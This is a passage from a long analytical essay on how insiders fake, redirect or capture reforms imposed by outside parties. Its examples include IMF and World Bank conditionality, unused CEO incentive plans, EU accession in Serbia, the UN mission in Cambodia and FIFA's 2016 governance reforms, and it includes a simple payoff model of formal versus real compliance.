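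Bunse and Fritz give several reasons for the high success rate. One is that many projects were in middle-income countries with strong incentives to reform. Another is that some projects aimed only to start a reform, change a law or make a technical improvement that left opportunities for rents and patronage intact. Such projects are politically easier to complete, and both the government and the bank official can prefer passing a new law to making it work. Bunse and Fritz think some gap between project success and real change is inevitable, but they warn lenders against drifting towards easy steps to have successes to report.

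### Company plans that stayed on paper

Companies provide a cleaner test, because their published accounts often show whether they did what they announced. In the 1980s, American pension funds and other large investors complained that chief executives answered to nobody. Many boards responded by adopting long-term incentive plans, which tie part of an executive's pay to performance targets over three to six years. But a plan doesn't change anyone's pay, or put any of the chief executive's money at risk, until the board makes grants under it.

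James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that 54 percent of the CEO long-term incentive plans they studied never led to a grant. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), they reported that unused plans were especially common in companies with powerful chief executives and in companies that had performed badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later ones may have adopted them mainly for appearances.

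In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) then asked what companies gained from an unused plan. They studied plans adopted between 1985 and 1991, using data on 408 large and medium-sized American companies. The stock market reacted favourably even to plans that companies didn't use. Investors could have identified these plans, because companies that made grants announced them in the same document as the plan. Westphal and Zajac suggest that each investor was trying to guess how the others would respond, and the others had welcomed such plans before.

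Investors at the time were also pressing companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board and to appoint more outside directors. Westphal and Zajac found that unused incentive plans made these reforms less likely. Both reforms are harder to fake than an incentive plan, and both threaten the chief executive's control. This resembles Hellman's partial reform equilibrium, in which those who gain from the first reforms block the next ones. Here, though, the first reform was largely for show, and its main value to the chief executive may have been that investors stopped asking for the next.

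Their later study, *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), covered share buyback programmes, in which the board authorises the company to buy some of its own shares. Buying them returns cash to shareholders that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks. The 412 companies studied adopted 544 programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year with a programme open, a company bought only 9 percent of the shares available under it.

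Westphal and Zajac measured the chief executive's power over the board by combining four things:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive took over
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned, since directors with large holdings have more power of their own

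Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock, but the effect of power alone was modest. A one-point rise on the power index, roughly one standard deviation, went with buying about 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year. Westphal and Zajac still describe politics inside the company as a strong predictor.

Companies bought back less stock if their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had left buyback programmes unused, especially when the chief executive was powerful. Unused incentive plans at those other companies had a similar effect. A company also tended to buy back less if it had left its own incentive plans unused. People who had seen one reform go unused without penalty seem to have learned that they could treat the next one the same way.

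A company that buys few shares has not necessarily broken a promise. A buyback programme permits a company to buy shares but usually sets no date, and the company may later need the cash or find its shares too expensive. Westphal and Zajac took account of cash flow, debt and share performance, but they could not observe why a particular board held back. They also measured how much power chief executives had, not whether they used it to limit buybacks. Weak implementation was more common where the chief executive had the means to arrange it, which is good evidence of a pattern but does not prove that any particular chief executive did so.

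Fashion may explain some of these empty policies better than self-interest does, since directors who copy another company's policy without much thought produce the same empty rule as a chief executive who wants one. Van Bekkum examined guidelines that tell executives to hold a certain amount of their company's stock. By 2010 about two-thirds of the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index had them, but companies applied them very loosely and managers' holdings did not rise. Van Bekkum treated the guidelines as a management fashion because they spread through directors who sat on several boards.

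### Courts that accept the form

In all these cases, the insiders failed to meet the outside party's standard. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how insiders can come to set the standard themselves. She called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law is supposed to govern partly determine its meaning. Her main example was American employment discrimination law.

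The process begins with a vague law, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds, but doesn't specify how to comply. Employers worried about lawsuits turned to personnel managers and lawyers, who recommended anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Because employers designed these structures themselves, they could ensure that their managers remained free to hire and promote as before. Westphal and Zajac cite a case in which Edelman and colleagues found that an affirmative action officer at a small college issued policies that conformed to the law but preserved discretion over hiring and promotion.

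As more employers adopted the same structures, people began to expect any law-abiding employer to have them. Lawyers cited them in court, and judges came to accept them as evidence that the employer had treated people fairly. In 1986 the Supreme Court held in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* that merely having a grievance procedure did not protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment. But in two 1998 decisions, it gave employers a defence in some cases of harassment by supervisors. An employer could escape liability if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided. Judges could still examine whether a procedure was any good, but the defence gave employers a strong reason to have one.

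Edelman and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, analysed a random sample of more than a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who merely mentioned an employer's compliance structure, those who treated it as relevant, and those who deferred to it, meaning that they inferred fair treatment from the structure's existence without examining whether it worked. These structures' influence on judges grew over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on features of the organisation that are hard to observe directly.

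Written opinions are an unrepresentative sample of disputes, because employers often settle the cases they expect to lose, so the trend could partly reflect which cases reached a judge. Some deference may also have been justified, since some grievance procedures do work, but Edelman objects that judges deferred without checking whether the procedures worked.

Legal endogeneity makes capture harder to detect because investigators look for it by checking compliance with the outside party's requirements. Suppose the electricity company's rules count anyone not on the payroll as independent, and the bank makes those rules the model for its next ten loans. A company could then appoint its chief executive's classmates and comply in full, and an investigator who looked only at the loan agreement would find nothing wrong. The same can happen when a regulator lets a technology firm define the privacy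 programme that an assessor will check.

### When practice follows form

The main objection is that a reform adopted only in form may eventually start to affect practice. An equal opportunity office needs staff, and the people who apply for such jobs often believe in equal opportunity. They join professional associations, learn what similar offices do elsewhere, and begin to expect their employer to take the policy seriously. After some years, insiders who set up an office for show may find that the staff they hired oppose them.

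*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) documents a government agency in a post-communist country that formally adopted new budgeting rules while its officials continued to allocate money in the old way. To keep up the appearance of following the rules, the agency had to recruit people who understood them. The recruits thought the rules were right, and as they gained influence, the agency began to follow them. This is only one agency, but it shows that decoupling formal rules from practice can undermine itself.

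The companies with incentive plans, by contrast, either made grants at once or made none during the study. Westphal and Zajac checked for grants from the year each company adopted its plan until the study ended, though for the most recent adopters that was only a year or so. Unused plans may have stayed unused because an incentive plan has no staff whose careers depend on it. If so, the electricity company's managers have less to fear from a code of conduct than from an audit office with four accountants.

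To tell the two paths apart, researchers need to measure both the rules and the conduct repeatedly. If form brings practice with a delay, the gap should narrow as the rules age, and older offices should do better work than new ones. If the form has replaced the practice, the gap will persist. Andrews's comparison of laws with practice cannot settle this, because a recent law that officials are still learning to apply looks the same as an old one they ignore. De Renzio's six-year period is probably too short to settle it either.

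An investigator who cannot wait that long can look at the office itself, starting with who appoints its head, who sets its budget and whether it has ever ruled against anyone powerful. An audit office that has caught only junior clerks may be honest but timid, or it may exist only for show. How managers respond to its first serious finding is more informative. If they change how they award contracts, the office has begun to work. If they cut its budget or replace its head, they wanted only the form, and their response is also evidence of steering, which is otherwise hard to get.

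## Using the reform for other purposes

A faction may gain more from an oversight body that works than from one that exists only for show. Suppose the electricity company's new board hires investigators and dismisses two department heads for taking bribes. Both were guilty, and both had opposed the chief executive. The investigators never see the contracts his friends hold. The bank would find a board that meets often, keeps proper minutes and acts on what it learns.

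Insiders have redirected a reform when the new institution works but serves them instead of its stated purpose. If they had only complied formally, the institution would do little, and an investigator could expose this by checking its activity. That check fails with a redirected board, because each dismissal looks like evidence that the board is doing its job. The investigator has to compare the people the board pursued with the people it left alone. A lender assessing a new anti-corruption agency, such as those Ukraine set up under foreign pressure, has to make the same comparison instead of only counting prosecutions.

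### Four ways an institution changes

Redirection usually happens without anyone repealing a rule. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) explains why a rule's effect can change so easily. People keep fighting over rules after adoption because rules give resources to some people and not to others. No rule is precise enough to cover every case, and the people who apply it are often not the people who wrote it. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change, all of which could happen at the electricity company.

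| Kind of change | What happens to the rules | Mahoney and Thelen's example | At the electricity company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Market institutions in China compete with state control and slowly overtake it | The company brings back a board of managers |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | European conservatives add voluntary pensions beside the public scheme | A managers' committee screens contracts before the board sees them |
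| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change around them | Japan's ruling party leaves electoral districts alone as voters move to the cities | The board reviews purchases only, and leasing becomes the normal way to get equipment |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people apply them to a new end | French employers use laws meant to strengthen unions to weaken them | The board investigates only the chief executive's rivals |

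Which kind to expect depends on whether defenders of the institution can veto changes to it and how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing its rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Layering | Drift |
| Weak vetoes | Displacement | Conversion |

When a reform's defenders are strong, opponents can't remove its rules or openly bend them, but they can add new rules alongside or let the old ones go out of date. When the defenders are weak, opponents can replace a clear rule. A vague rule is easier to keep and use for something else.

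Mahoney and Thelen count two kinds of veto, one over a rule's text and one over how people apply it. An outside party often has only the first. The bank may have to approve any amendment to the company's statutes, but nobody from the bank attends the meeting at which managers decide which contracts to send to the board. The bank can strongly defend the reform's wording, but hardly anyone defends the reform in daily use. If the rules also leave a lot to judgement, conversion is likely.

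In the early 1980s, France's Socialist government imposed the Auroux laws on companies to strengthen the country's weak unions by giving workers more of a voice in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to build forms of representation inside each firm, which then competed with the unions. Collective bargaining, which the laws were supposed to strengthen, became weaker. Mahoney and Thelen take the case from the political scientist Chris Howell, who traced the ambiguities to a compromise between the different aims of the laws' own supporters, a minority of whom wanted workers to manage firms themselves.

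Discretion can also make a reform stronger. The commission that enforces American employment discrimination law began in 1964 as a deliberately weak compromise. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law so broadly that the United States gained one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. By Edelman's account, judges later let employers satisfy the same statute with grievance procedures. Whether discretion strengthens or weakens a reform depends on who holds it, and that can change over a few decades.

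### Choosing who pays

Structural adjustment loans, which the IMF and the World Bank made to many African governments from around 1980, required spending cuts, freer trade and the sale of state companies. A lender that requires a government to spend less may still have little control over what the government cuts.

Suppose a government has a budget of $1 billion, of which $800 million pays for clinics, schools and roads. The other $200 million pays for the presidency, the army and ministry jobs that the president hands to supporters. Its lender requires a cut of $100 million. An even cut would take $20 million from the president's supporters, so he takes the whole amount from the clinics, schools and roads. He meets the target and can blame the lender for the closed clinics, while his supporters' share of the budget rises from 20 to over 22 percent.

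Van de Walle (2001), whose term "ventriloquism" De Renzio borrowed, describes the wider pattern as a "partial reform syndrome". In his account, African governments tended to protect the spending that kept the political elite loyal, while public investment and basic services decayed or passed to foreign donors. In *African economies and the politics of permanent crisis, 1979-1999*, he puts most of the blame for failed adjustment on the state itself, whereas earlier explanations had often blamed external pressure or interest groups that stopped governments from acting. Leaders relied on clientelism, handing out jobs and favours in return for support. Many officials also did not believe in the reforms, and the state often lacked the capacity to carry them out.

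These rulers could protect what they already had by deciding who would lose from the reform. Unlike the winners in Hellman's account, they did not need to have gained anything from its early steps.

Whether the president in the example has captured the reform depends on the terms of the loan agreement. If it requires only a smaller deficit, he has carried out the whole reform, however badly the public has fared. If it also commits him to protecting clinics or shrinking the political payroll, he has carried out only the parts that spare his supporters. A lender that specifies only a total lets the ruler choose how to reach it and makes it harder to accuse him of capture.

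### Speaking for the country

Outside parties usually negotiate with the government of the day. This gives the people who take part in the negotiations advantages over domestic rivals who don't, including parliaments, courts and the opposition.

The European Union's dealings with the Western Balkans are the best-studied example. A candidate for membership must adopt the Union's body of law and meet standards on democracy and the rule of law. Richter and Wunsch (2019), in *How EU conditionality entrenches state capture in the Western Balkans*, observe that the region's governments have complied more and more with the formal conditions while democracy has stagnated or declined. They explain the gap by state capture, and they argue that the accession process has helped to entrench it in three ways, which they call money, power and glory:

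- Pressure to free markets before a proper legal framework existed let a small elite make private gains and build networks that influence politics.
- Conditions handed down from above left little room for domestic debate and weakened the bodies that might have held the government to account.
- Progress towards membership, and frequent meetings with senior European officials, made the rulers look legitimate.

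*EU impact in the Western Balkans*, a chapter of a report by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes how the Serbian government passed more than 57 percent of parliamentary acts under an urgent procedure in 2015. The government used the need to adopt EU law as its excuse, and the procedure let it avoid wider consultation in parliament. This weakened parliament, one of the institutions that EU membership is supposed to strengthen.

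Clingendael also reports that European leaders praised Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić. Donald Tusk, then president of the European Council, called him a "soulmate", and Angela Merkel commended his record on reform. Friendly media could present such remarks as proof that the government was leading the country into Europe, and the remarks reached far more people than the European Commission's written criticisms. The EU also continued to grant formal rewards. Tzifakis and Vasdoka write in *A Strategic–Relational Approach to European Union Enlargement* that between 2015 and 2022 the EU opened negotiations on 22 chapters of the accession process with Serbia and 17 with Montenegro, although the Commission's annual reports noted that reform had stalled.

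Richter and Wunsch claim that the EU contributed to state capture unintentionally, not that it caused it. The article behind their summary, *Money, Power, Glory*, tests the three links by checking whether events in Serbia fit the argument's predictions. One country can show that the links are plausible, but not how Serbia would have developed without the accession process. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Reclaiming the fundamentals* (2022) goes further, describing an accession process turned into a mechanism for state capture, which lets harmful practices become legal by the back door.

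Later events in Serbia suggest that the ruling party did not need the EU's demands as cover. Eunews reported that in January 2026 the party passed five laws on courts and prosecutors by 138 votes to 37. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that parliament again used the urgent procedure and held no public consultation. Because a single member of parliament had proposed the laws, rather than the government, nobody had to obtain opinions from the competent bodies. Brussels called the changes a significant step backwards. The opposition says the laws give the government more control over the judiciary, while their sponsor says they return to the state a part of the judiciary that others had taken over.

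United Nations peacebuilding missions give the chosen negotiators even more advantages. Barma (2017), in *International Intervention and Elite Incentives*, studies Cambodia, East Timor and Afghanistan, where the UN took on some government functions for two or three years and then held an election. The UN couldn't govern alone, so it chose domestic counterparts. This gave them official recognition, as well as money and jobs to distribute, before they ran in the election.

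Four Cambodian factions signed a peace agreement in 1991. A council representing all of them held the country's sovereignty, but one faction, Hun Sen's State of Cambodia, already ran the ministries and the provinces. The UN mission was supposed to supervise five areas of government, including defence, finance and information, so that nobody could use the state to win votes. Although the mission had 22,000 people and a far larger budget than any earlier peace operation, it still needed Hun Sen's officials to keep the country running, and many at the UN feared that pushing them too hard would wreck the peace. Late in 1992 the mission gave up on the full settlement and concentrated on the election. Voters turned out in large numbers in May 1993, and Hun Sen's party lost but kept its hold on the state.

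Barma argues that this result follows from the design of such missions, which try to build a working state and a competitive democracy at the same time. Building a working state requires continuity, which favours whoever already runs it. In Cambodia, the faction that gained had controlled the ministries before the UN arrived, so the mission strengthened its existing position.

### Inviting the conditions in

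Insiders sometimes ask for outside pressure to reform, rather than just making the best of it. According to *The IMF and economic development* (Vreeland 2003), governments turn to the IMF for two reasons, to get a loan and to have conditions imposed on them. Tanzania wanted the money with weak conditions in 1976, but by 1986 it wanted both the money and the conditions. Uruguay did not need a loan in 1990 and entered an agreement purely for the conditions.

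A government might want outside conditions if its president favours a reform that others can block. Suppose the president wants to cut pensions, but a party in his coalition depends on pensioners' votes. The party can reject the cut without hurting itself. Once the president has promised the cut to the IMF, rejecting it also means breaking an international agreement, which may alarm the country's creditors. The party then has more reason to accept the cut, even though it still opposes it.

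If this is right, presidents who face many opponents able to block their policies should turn to the IMF most. Vreeland (2004) argues that they do, but that the IMF is less likely to conclude agreements with them because those opponents may still block the policies after an agreement is signed.

A president can use the IMF against domestic opponents without capturing the reform. If he carries out everything in the agreement, he resembles the finance director who wanted honest directors because they would ruin her rival. Capture begins when he uses the negotiations to include conditions that hurt his opponents and leave out those that would hurt his friends. The programme might then cut public wages, which the unions care about, but not tax exemptions for his donors.

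Vreeland also estimates that IMF programmes reduced growth and increased income inequality, which makes it more important to know who chose the conditions. These effects are hard to estimate because governments that want conditions are more likely to sign up and may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Whether anyone intended it

In all these cases, one can object that scholars see an elite come out of a reform stronger and conclude from this that the elite planned the result. Mahoney and Thelen themselves warn that a change can be a by-product of a struggle in which nobody sought it. The evidence of intent is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

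The evidence that insiders steered the reform is best for Cambodia. A progress report by the UN mission found that senior State of Cambodia officials had instructed ministries and provincial administrations in how not to cooperate with it. Barma takes this from an earlier study by Michael Doyle, who wrote that the regime "simply administered around" the mission. The mission was a party to the dispute, so its report is not a neutral record. The instructions prove that officials meant to keep control of the state, but not that anyone planned in 1991 to use the UN's recognition as a political asset.

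Uruguay's government signed a loan agreement when it had no need of the money, so it must have wanted something else from it. That choice is more convincing evidence than who did well afterwards, because it was made before anybody knew the outcome. The motive is still inferred, however, and there is a rival explanation. *IMF as Signal* (Jeong, 2025) suggests that incumbents can use the IMF to persuade their opponents instead of forcing them to give way. The opposition has reason to doubt what incumbents say about the cost of a reform, because incumbents know more about it. Accepting a programme with extra burdens makes their claims credible, so a president might invite conditions to win an honest argument. Uruguay also does not show how common the practice is. Vreeland's article on the same question, *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?*, draws on a data set covering 199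 countries, but it uses two selected cases to illustrate that the motive can matter.

The Balkan evidence that leaders use the accession process deliberately is thinner than the number of studies suggests. Each of the three links could operate without a plan. For example, a prime minister may enjoy being photographed with Merkel and have no further motive. Tzifakis and Vasdoka concede that it is hard to tell whether a government complied out of strategy or because the EU left it little choice. They looked instead at cases where leaders tried to set the terms, such as the implied threat that Serbia would align with Russia if the EU objected to Serbia's democratic decline. EU institutions temporarily dropped several reform requests but did not lower the requirements for membership. So leaders do bargain deliberately, which makes it more believable that they also use the accession process deliberately.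 The clearest sign of this is the Serbian government's habit of citing EU law to justify the urgent procedure, though a real backlog of laws could explain some of the haste.

Intent is hardest to establish for African adjustment, because clientelism, disbelief and incapacity can all produce the same stalled reform. A finance minister who thinks free imports will destroy local factories may delay the reform even with no stake in those factories. Budgets could help separate these explanations. A government that can't control its spending should overspend more or less everywhere, so one that overspends on the presidency every year but never on clinics is probably doing so deliberately.

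### FIFA after the indictments

FIFA, which governs world football, is a useful test because people who lost their posts there publicly described what had happened. In May 2015 American prosecutors charged nine football officials and five businessmen over bribes and kickbacks worth more than $150 million, most of them for the right to broadcast and market tournaments. Swiss police arrested seven of the officials in Zurich the same day. More indictments followed in December, and large sponsors called for change. FIFA also had a legal reason to look serious about reform, since prosecutors were treating it as the victim of its corrupt officials rather than a defendant.

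The prosecutors did not write the reforms. A committee set up by FIFA, under the Swiss lawyer François Carrard, drafted them, and the national football associations approved them in February 2016, on the day they elected Gianni Infantino as president. The main changes were:

- a council to set strategy, with a separate administration to run the business
- a limit of three four-year terms for the president and council members
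- publication of what the president and other senior people earn
- at least one woman on the council from each of the six regional confederations
- independent checks on whether candidates for office were fit to hold it

The last of these depended on committees that were supposed to be independent of the president. An ethics committee investigated and judged misconduct, an audit and compliance committee monitored the finances, and a new governance committee vetted candidates. Miguel Maduro, a former advocate general at the EU's highest court, became head of the governance committee.

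Within three months, in May 2016, the associations gave the council power to appoint and dismiss members of these committees for the next year. Domenico Scala, who headed the audit and compliance committee, resigned in protest, saying that the change destroyed the committees' independence. FIFA replied that he had misunderstood the change, which it described as a temporary measure to fill empty seats quickly.

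In March 2017 the governance committee barred Vitaly Mutko from seeking another term on the council. Mutko was a deputy prime minister of Russia, which was to host the next World Cup, and the committee held that a serving minister was not politically neutral. Two months later, the council left Maduro off the list of committee heads it drew up for the associations to approve. It also left off both heads of the ethics committee, Cornel Borbély and Hans-Joachim Eckert, who said they had hundreds of cases open. FIFA said it replaced the three men because their terms had ended, their successors were distinguished experts, and the new committees better reflected the world's regions and included more women. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler and Navi Pillay, a former UN human rights chief, then resigned from the governance committee.

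Maduro told a British parliamentary committee in September 2017 that Infantino and FIFA's secretary general had pressed him to let Mutko stand. FIFA did not deny that they had talked, but said that such exchanges between its administration and its committees were normal and did not amount to undue influence. Maduro and Weiler also argued that the problem went beyond one president. A FIFA president needs the votes of football officials around the world, and the committees existed to police those same officials, so a president who lets the committees work freely risks losing their support. They concluded that FIFA would not reform unless an outside authority forced it to.

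The case meets the first test for capture, partial adoption, because FIFA kept the committees but not the security that would have let their heads rule against powerful people. Steering is also better documented than in most cases. The council chose the list, and Maduro, who had direct knowledge, says the president's side had tried to influence one of the committees. He had lost his post and had reason to be angry, but both sides agree that the contact he described took place. FIFA's own reasons explain only part of what it did. The wish for diversity may explain why it chose María Claudia Rojas, a Colombian judge, to lead investigations, but not why it replaced Eckert, a German, with a Greek judge, or why it removed all three heads at once with so many cases open.

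The evidence is weakest on the third test, benefit to the faction. Losing three independent heads plainly suited officials who had something to fear from them. But the new ethics committee went on banning people, including Ahmad Ahmad, the president of African football, in 2020. To show that FIFA had redirected the committee, and not just changed its leadership, an investigator would need to compare the complaints it pursued with the ones it dropped, and most of those files are confidential. It is also unclear whether the reform was imposed at all. The indictments created the pressure, but no court or prosecutor set out what FIFA had to do, so the reform can be measured only against the purpose FIFA itself stated. The record suggests that insiders most likely captured the oversight committees and may also have redirected them, though the redirection is unproven.

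Much of the rest survived. FIFA still publishes its president's pay, reserves council seats for women and checks candidates' eligibility. The term limit also remains in the statutes, but in 2022 the council decided that Infantino's first three years or so did not count towards it, which allows him to stay until 2031. The 2016 reforms had also cut the number of standing committees from 26 to nine, but in 2024 the associations voted to allow 35. A president can offer the paid seats on these committees to allies.

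## Why outside parties struggle to enforce what they impose

FIFA's insiders could decide for themselves when they had reformed enough. A lender is better placed to enforce reform, because it writes its demands into an agreement and controls money that the insiders want. Even so, lenders have had great difficulty getting the reforms they paid for. Collier (2001), who was then directing the World Bank's research group, concluded in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality* that the Bank's loan conditions had been largely ineffective, and that where policies did change, governments had chosen the changes themselves.

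### How conditionality works

A government that turns to the IMF is usually short of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts. *Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs, 2018) describes how the IMF lends to it. IMF staff draft a programme, negotiate it with the government and record the government's promises in a letter of intent. Some of these promises are prior actions, which the government must carry out before it receives any money. Once the IMF's Executive Board approves the programme, the IMF pays the first instalment, or tranche. Staff then review progress, usually every three months, and each review the government passes releases another tranche. If the government has missed a binding condition, staff can ask the Board to excuse the failure with a waiver so that payments continue. Without a waiver, the programme stops until the two sides agree on new terms,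 and some programmes never restart.

Collier points out that when donors pay for reforms, the reforms belong to the donors. He describes an African head of state who grew annoyed with donors' complaints about political rights in his country and threatened to reverse his reforms unless the complaints stopped. The threat made sense only because both sides regarded the reforms as the donors'. The money can also make reform less urgent, because governments often reform in response to a crisis, and a loan can relieve that crisis.

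### When formal compliance pays

When the electricity company's managers weighed an honest board against new statutes, their only risk was discovery, since the bank would then withdraw the loan. In practice a lender may discover a fake and do nothing. A fuller model therefore separates the chance of discovery from the chance of punishment. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real loan. The insiders' choice depends on six quantities:

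- *B*, the value of outside approval, which includes the money and any standing at home that insiders gain from being the lender's chosen partners
- *R*, the rent they lose if they reform for real
- *c*, the cost of formal compliance
- *q*, the chance that the outside party exposes a fake
- *s*, the chance that it punishes a fake it has exposed
- *F*, a fine on top of the loss of *B*

In the example, *B* is 100, *R* is 60, *c* is 5, *F* is 50, *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.3.

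| Choice | What the insiders get | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the reform | 0 | 0 |
| Reform for real | *B* − *R* | 40 |
| Comply formally | *B* − *c* − *q* × *s* × (*B* + *F*) | 72.5 |

Formal compliance beats real reform if

*c* + *q* × *s* × (*B* + *F*) < *R*

and it beats refusal if

*c* + *q* × *s* × (*B* + *F*) < *B*

The left-hand side of both conditions is the expected cost of faking, which is 27.5 in the example. Insiders will fake the reform whenever that cost is below both the rent they are protecting and the value of approval.

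Real reform is the better choice only if *q* × *s* exceeds (*R* − *c*) / (*B* + *F*), which is 55 divided by 150, or about 0.37. In the example, *q* × *s* is only 0.15. Better inspection alone cannot raise it enough while *s* stays at 0.3. Even if the bank's inspectors caught every fake, raising *q* to 1, *q* × *s* would be 0.3, and faking would yield 50, compared with 40 from real reform. A larger fine could make real reform the better choice, but with *q* and *s* at their original values, it would have to rise from 50 to about 267.

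Strict enforcement can also lead insiders to refuse the loan instead of making the reforms the lender wants. If they would lose 120 from real reform and gain only 100 from approval, they will never choose real reform. Once *q* × *s* passes about 0.63, they stop faking reform and turn down the loan.

The model treats the insiders as one person, with no disagreement among them. It also leaves out honest failures, such as a government missing a target because of a drought. A lender that punished every miss would punish that government too. Finally, the model takes *s* as given, when in practice the lender decides each time whether to punish, and insiders notice what it did last time.

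### Seeing less than the insiders

In the early 1990s the Ugandan government paid primary schools a grant for costs other than wages, largely with donors' money. The World Bank was monitoring the grant as part of a structural adjustment programme. The ministry's accounts showed regular payments, and the Bank's own analysis, based on central government figures, suggested that the money was reaching the poor. But enrolment was not rising. Svensson and Ritva Reinikka surveyed 250 randomly chosen schools and found that only 13 percent of the money reached the schools between 1991 and 1995, and that most schools got nothing (Svensson 2006, *The institutional economics of foreign aid*). Local officials and politicians had kept the rest or spent it on politics.

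Svensson blames the distance between the people who pay for aid and the people it is meant for. Taxpayers in the donor country can vote their government out but never see the school, while the Ugandan parents who could see it had no vote there. Most of those parents had never heard of the grant. Donors' staff also had little reason to find out how projects turned out. Only 2 percent of those interviewed at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, said promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed.

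After the survey became public, the Ugandan government began advertising in newspapers how much money it had sent and when. By 2001 schools were receiving an average of 80 percent of their money, and Reinikka and Svensson credit the advertisements with a significant part of the improvement. The advertisements helped parents and head teachers detect theft, and unlike the donors' staff, they had a strong reason to complain about it. A lender's own inspectors can also detect theft, but they lack that reason to complain and may overlook the theft if insiders bribe them.

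Donors did not necessarily learn from this. In Tanzania a few years later, they believed that one ministry ran the primary education programme they were funding, when three did. Only about a fifth of the money paid out for school books reached the schools.

### Paying before the reform is finished

A lender has the most influence before it pays, because it cannot easily take back money that the insiders have spent. In the model, suppose the insiders have already received half of *B* when the bank exposes them. They stand to lose 100 instead of 150, so *q* × *s* has to exceed 0.55 to make real reform worthwhile. If they have received all of *B*, they can lose only the fine, and the threshold rises to 1.1. Even certain punishment would not be enough then, because no probability can exceed 1.

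Tranches and prior actions are meant to hold some money back, but they don't help after the final payment. Collier calls this a time-consistency problem. A government that doesn't want a reform has little reason to keep it up once the money has arrived, and one that does want it usually doesn't need the money.

His best-known example is Kenya, which he says sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank five times in 15 years. He does not say which reform he means, but opening up the market for cereals, above all maize, is a likely candidate. O'Brien and Ryan (1999) describe one such bargain in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, the Bank's case study of Kenya. In 1982 the Bank agreed to lend $130.9 million for structural adjustment, on conditions that included liberalising the cereals market. Dissatisfied with the government's progress, it held back the second tranche of $50 million for nine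 months. It paid early in 1984, although Kenya had not fully met the conditions, especially those on cereals.

The lenders were sometimes stricter. The IMF cancelled a loan to Kenya in January 1982, after Kenya had drawn little more than a third of it. It agreed to another the same year, cancelled that one in January 1983, and then agreed to a third. The Bank stopped a 1991 agricultural loan partway through, lent for structural adjustment again in 1996, and cancelled part of that loan in 1998. Some of these cancellations may have had causes other than broken promises, but any that were punishments didn't last. In the model, insiders who are punished lose the whole of *B*, whereas a government that can expect a new loan within a year or two loses much less.

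Collier thinks selling the same reform repeatedly destroyed governments' credibility with both donors and private investors. Even governments that believed in their reforms lost credibility with investors, because donors claimed the credit and investors could not tell who had really wanted the reforms.

### Reasons to keep paying

A lender that has caught a government faking reform may still prefer to pay. Svensson traces this partly to how donors budget. Parliament or head office first allocates a sum to each country, and officials decide later whether to release it. By then they usually can't spend the money anywhere else, so withholding it gains them nothing, and leaving it unspent may shrink next year's budget. In many of Sida's country departments, as much as 40 percent of spending went out in the last two months of the budget cycle.

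If officials do think this way, we would expect governments to get their money whether or not they reform. *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It* (Svensson, 2003) tested this on 200 structural adjustment programmes. It found no correlation between whether a government had carried out its reforms and how much of the promised money donors had paid by the time those reforms were due. Svensson later called this evidence preliminary, but it is still the most direct sign that *s* was low, because it concerns what donors did with the money rather than what they said.

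Svensson's remedy is to give the aid official a reason to withhold money. If a donor has promised $100 million to each of two countries, withholding money from one leaves an embarrassing sum unspent. If the donor instead promises the pair $200 million, divided according to how far each has reformed, any money withheld from one goes to the other. Comparing the two countries also helps to identify honest failures, since a drought that hits both should set both back.

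Lenders also have earlier loans to protect. A government that loses its next tranche may stop repaying what it already owes, which gives the lender a reason to overlook broken promises. Collier cites another study by Svensson in which payments depended more on how indebted a country was than on whether it had met its conditions.

Foreign policy can have the same effect. O'Brien and Ryan note that Kenya sided with the West throughout the Cold War, and that the end of the war removed most of the geopolitical reason for aiding the country. Donors froze aid in November 1991, but geopolitics alone cannot explain the freeze. By then Kenya's economy had worsened, its politics had hardened, and donors were beginning to ask for democracy. Data on many countries are also inconclusive. Reinsberg and colleagues found that countries that voted with the G7, the group of large rich democracies, more than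 average at the United Nations had a larger share of their IMF conditions waived, but the difference did not hold after accounting for other features of the programmes.

### Too many demands

Lenders often responded to disappointing results by adding conditions. *Governance-related Conditionalities of the International Financial Institutions* (Kapur and Webb, 2000) reports that the average World Bank adjustment loan had 32 conditions in the early 1980s and 56 by the end of the decade. Many later promises were too vague to enforce. Senegal, for example, agreed to "pursue the development of animal production". In the 1990s the lenders extended their conditions to how countries were governed. *'Policy Externalisation' Inherent Failure* (Sindzingre, 2016) argues that they should instead have questioned the practice of exchanging money for reform.

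Reinsberg and colleagues explain the growth of IMF conditions as a common-pool problem. In a shared fishing ground, each crew keeps its whole catch but bears only a small part of the damage from overfishing, so together they take too much. IMF departments that specialise in subjects such as tax, law or banking comment on each draft programme and can in effect veto it. Each wants to be seen promoting reform, so it insists on its own conditions. Together, these conditions make the government less likely to manage the whole programme, and the IMF as a whole bears the consequences.

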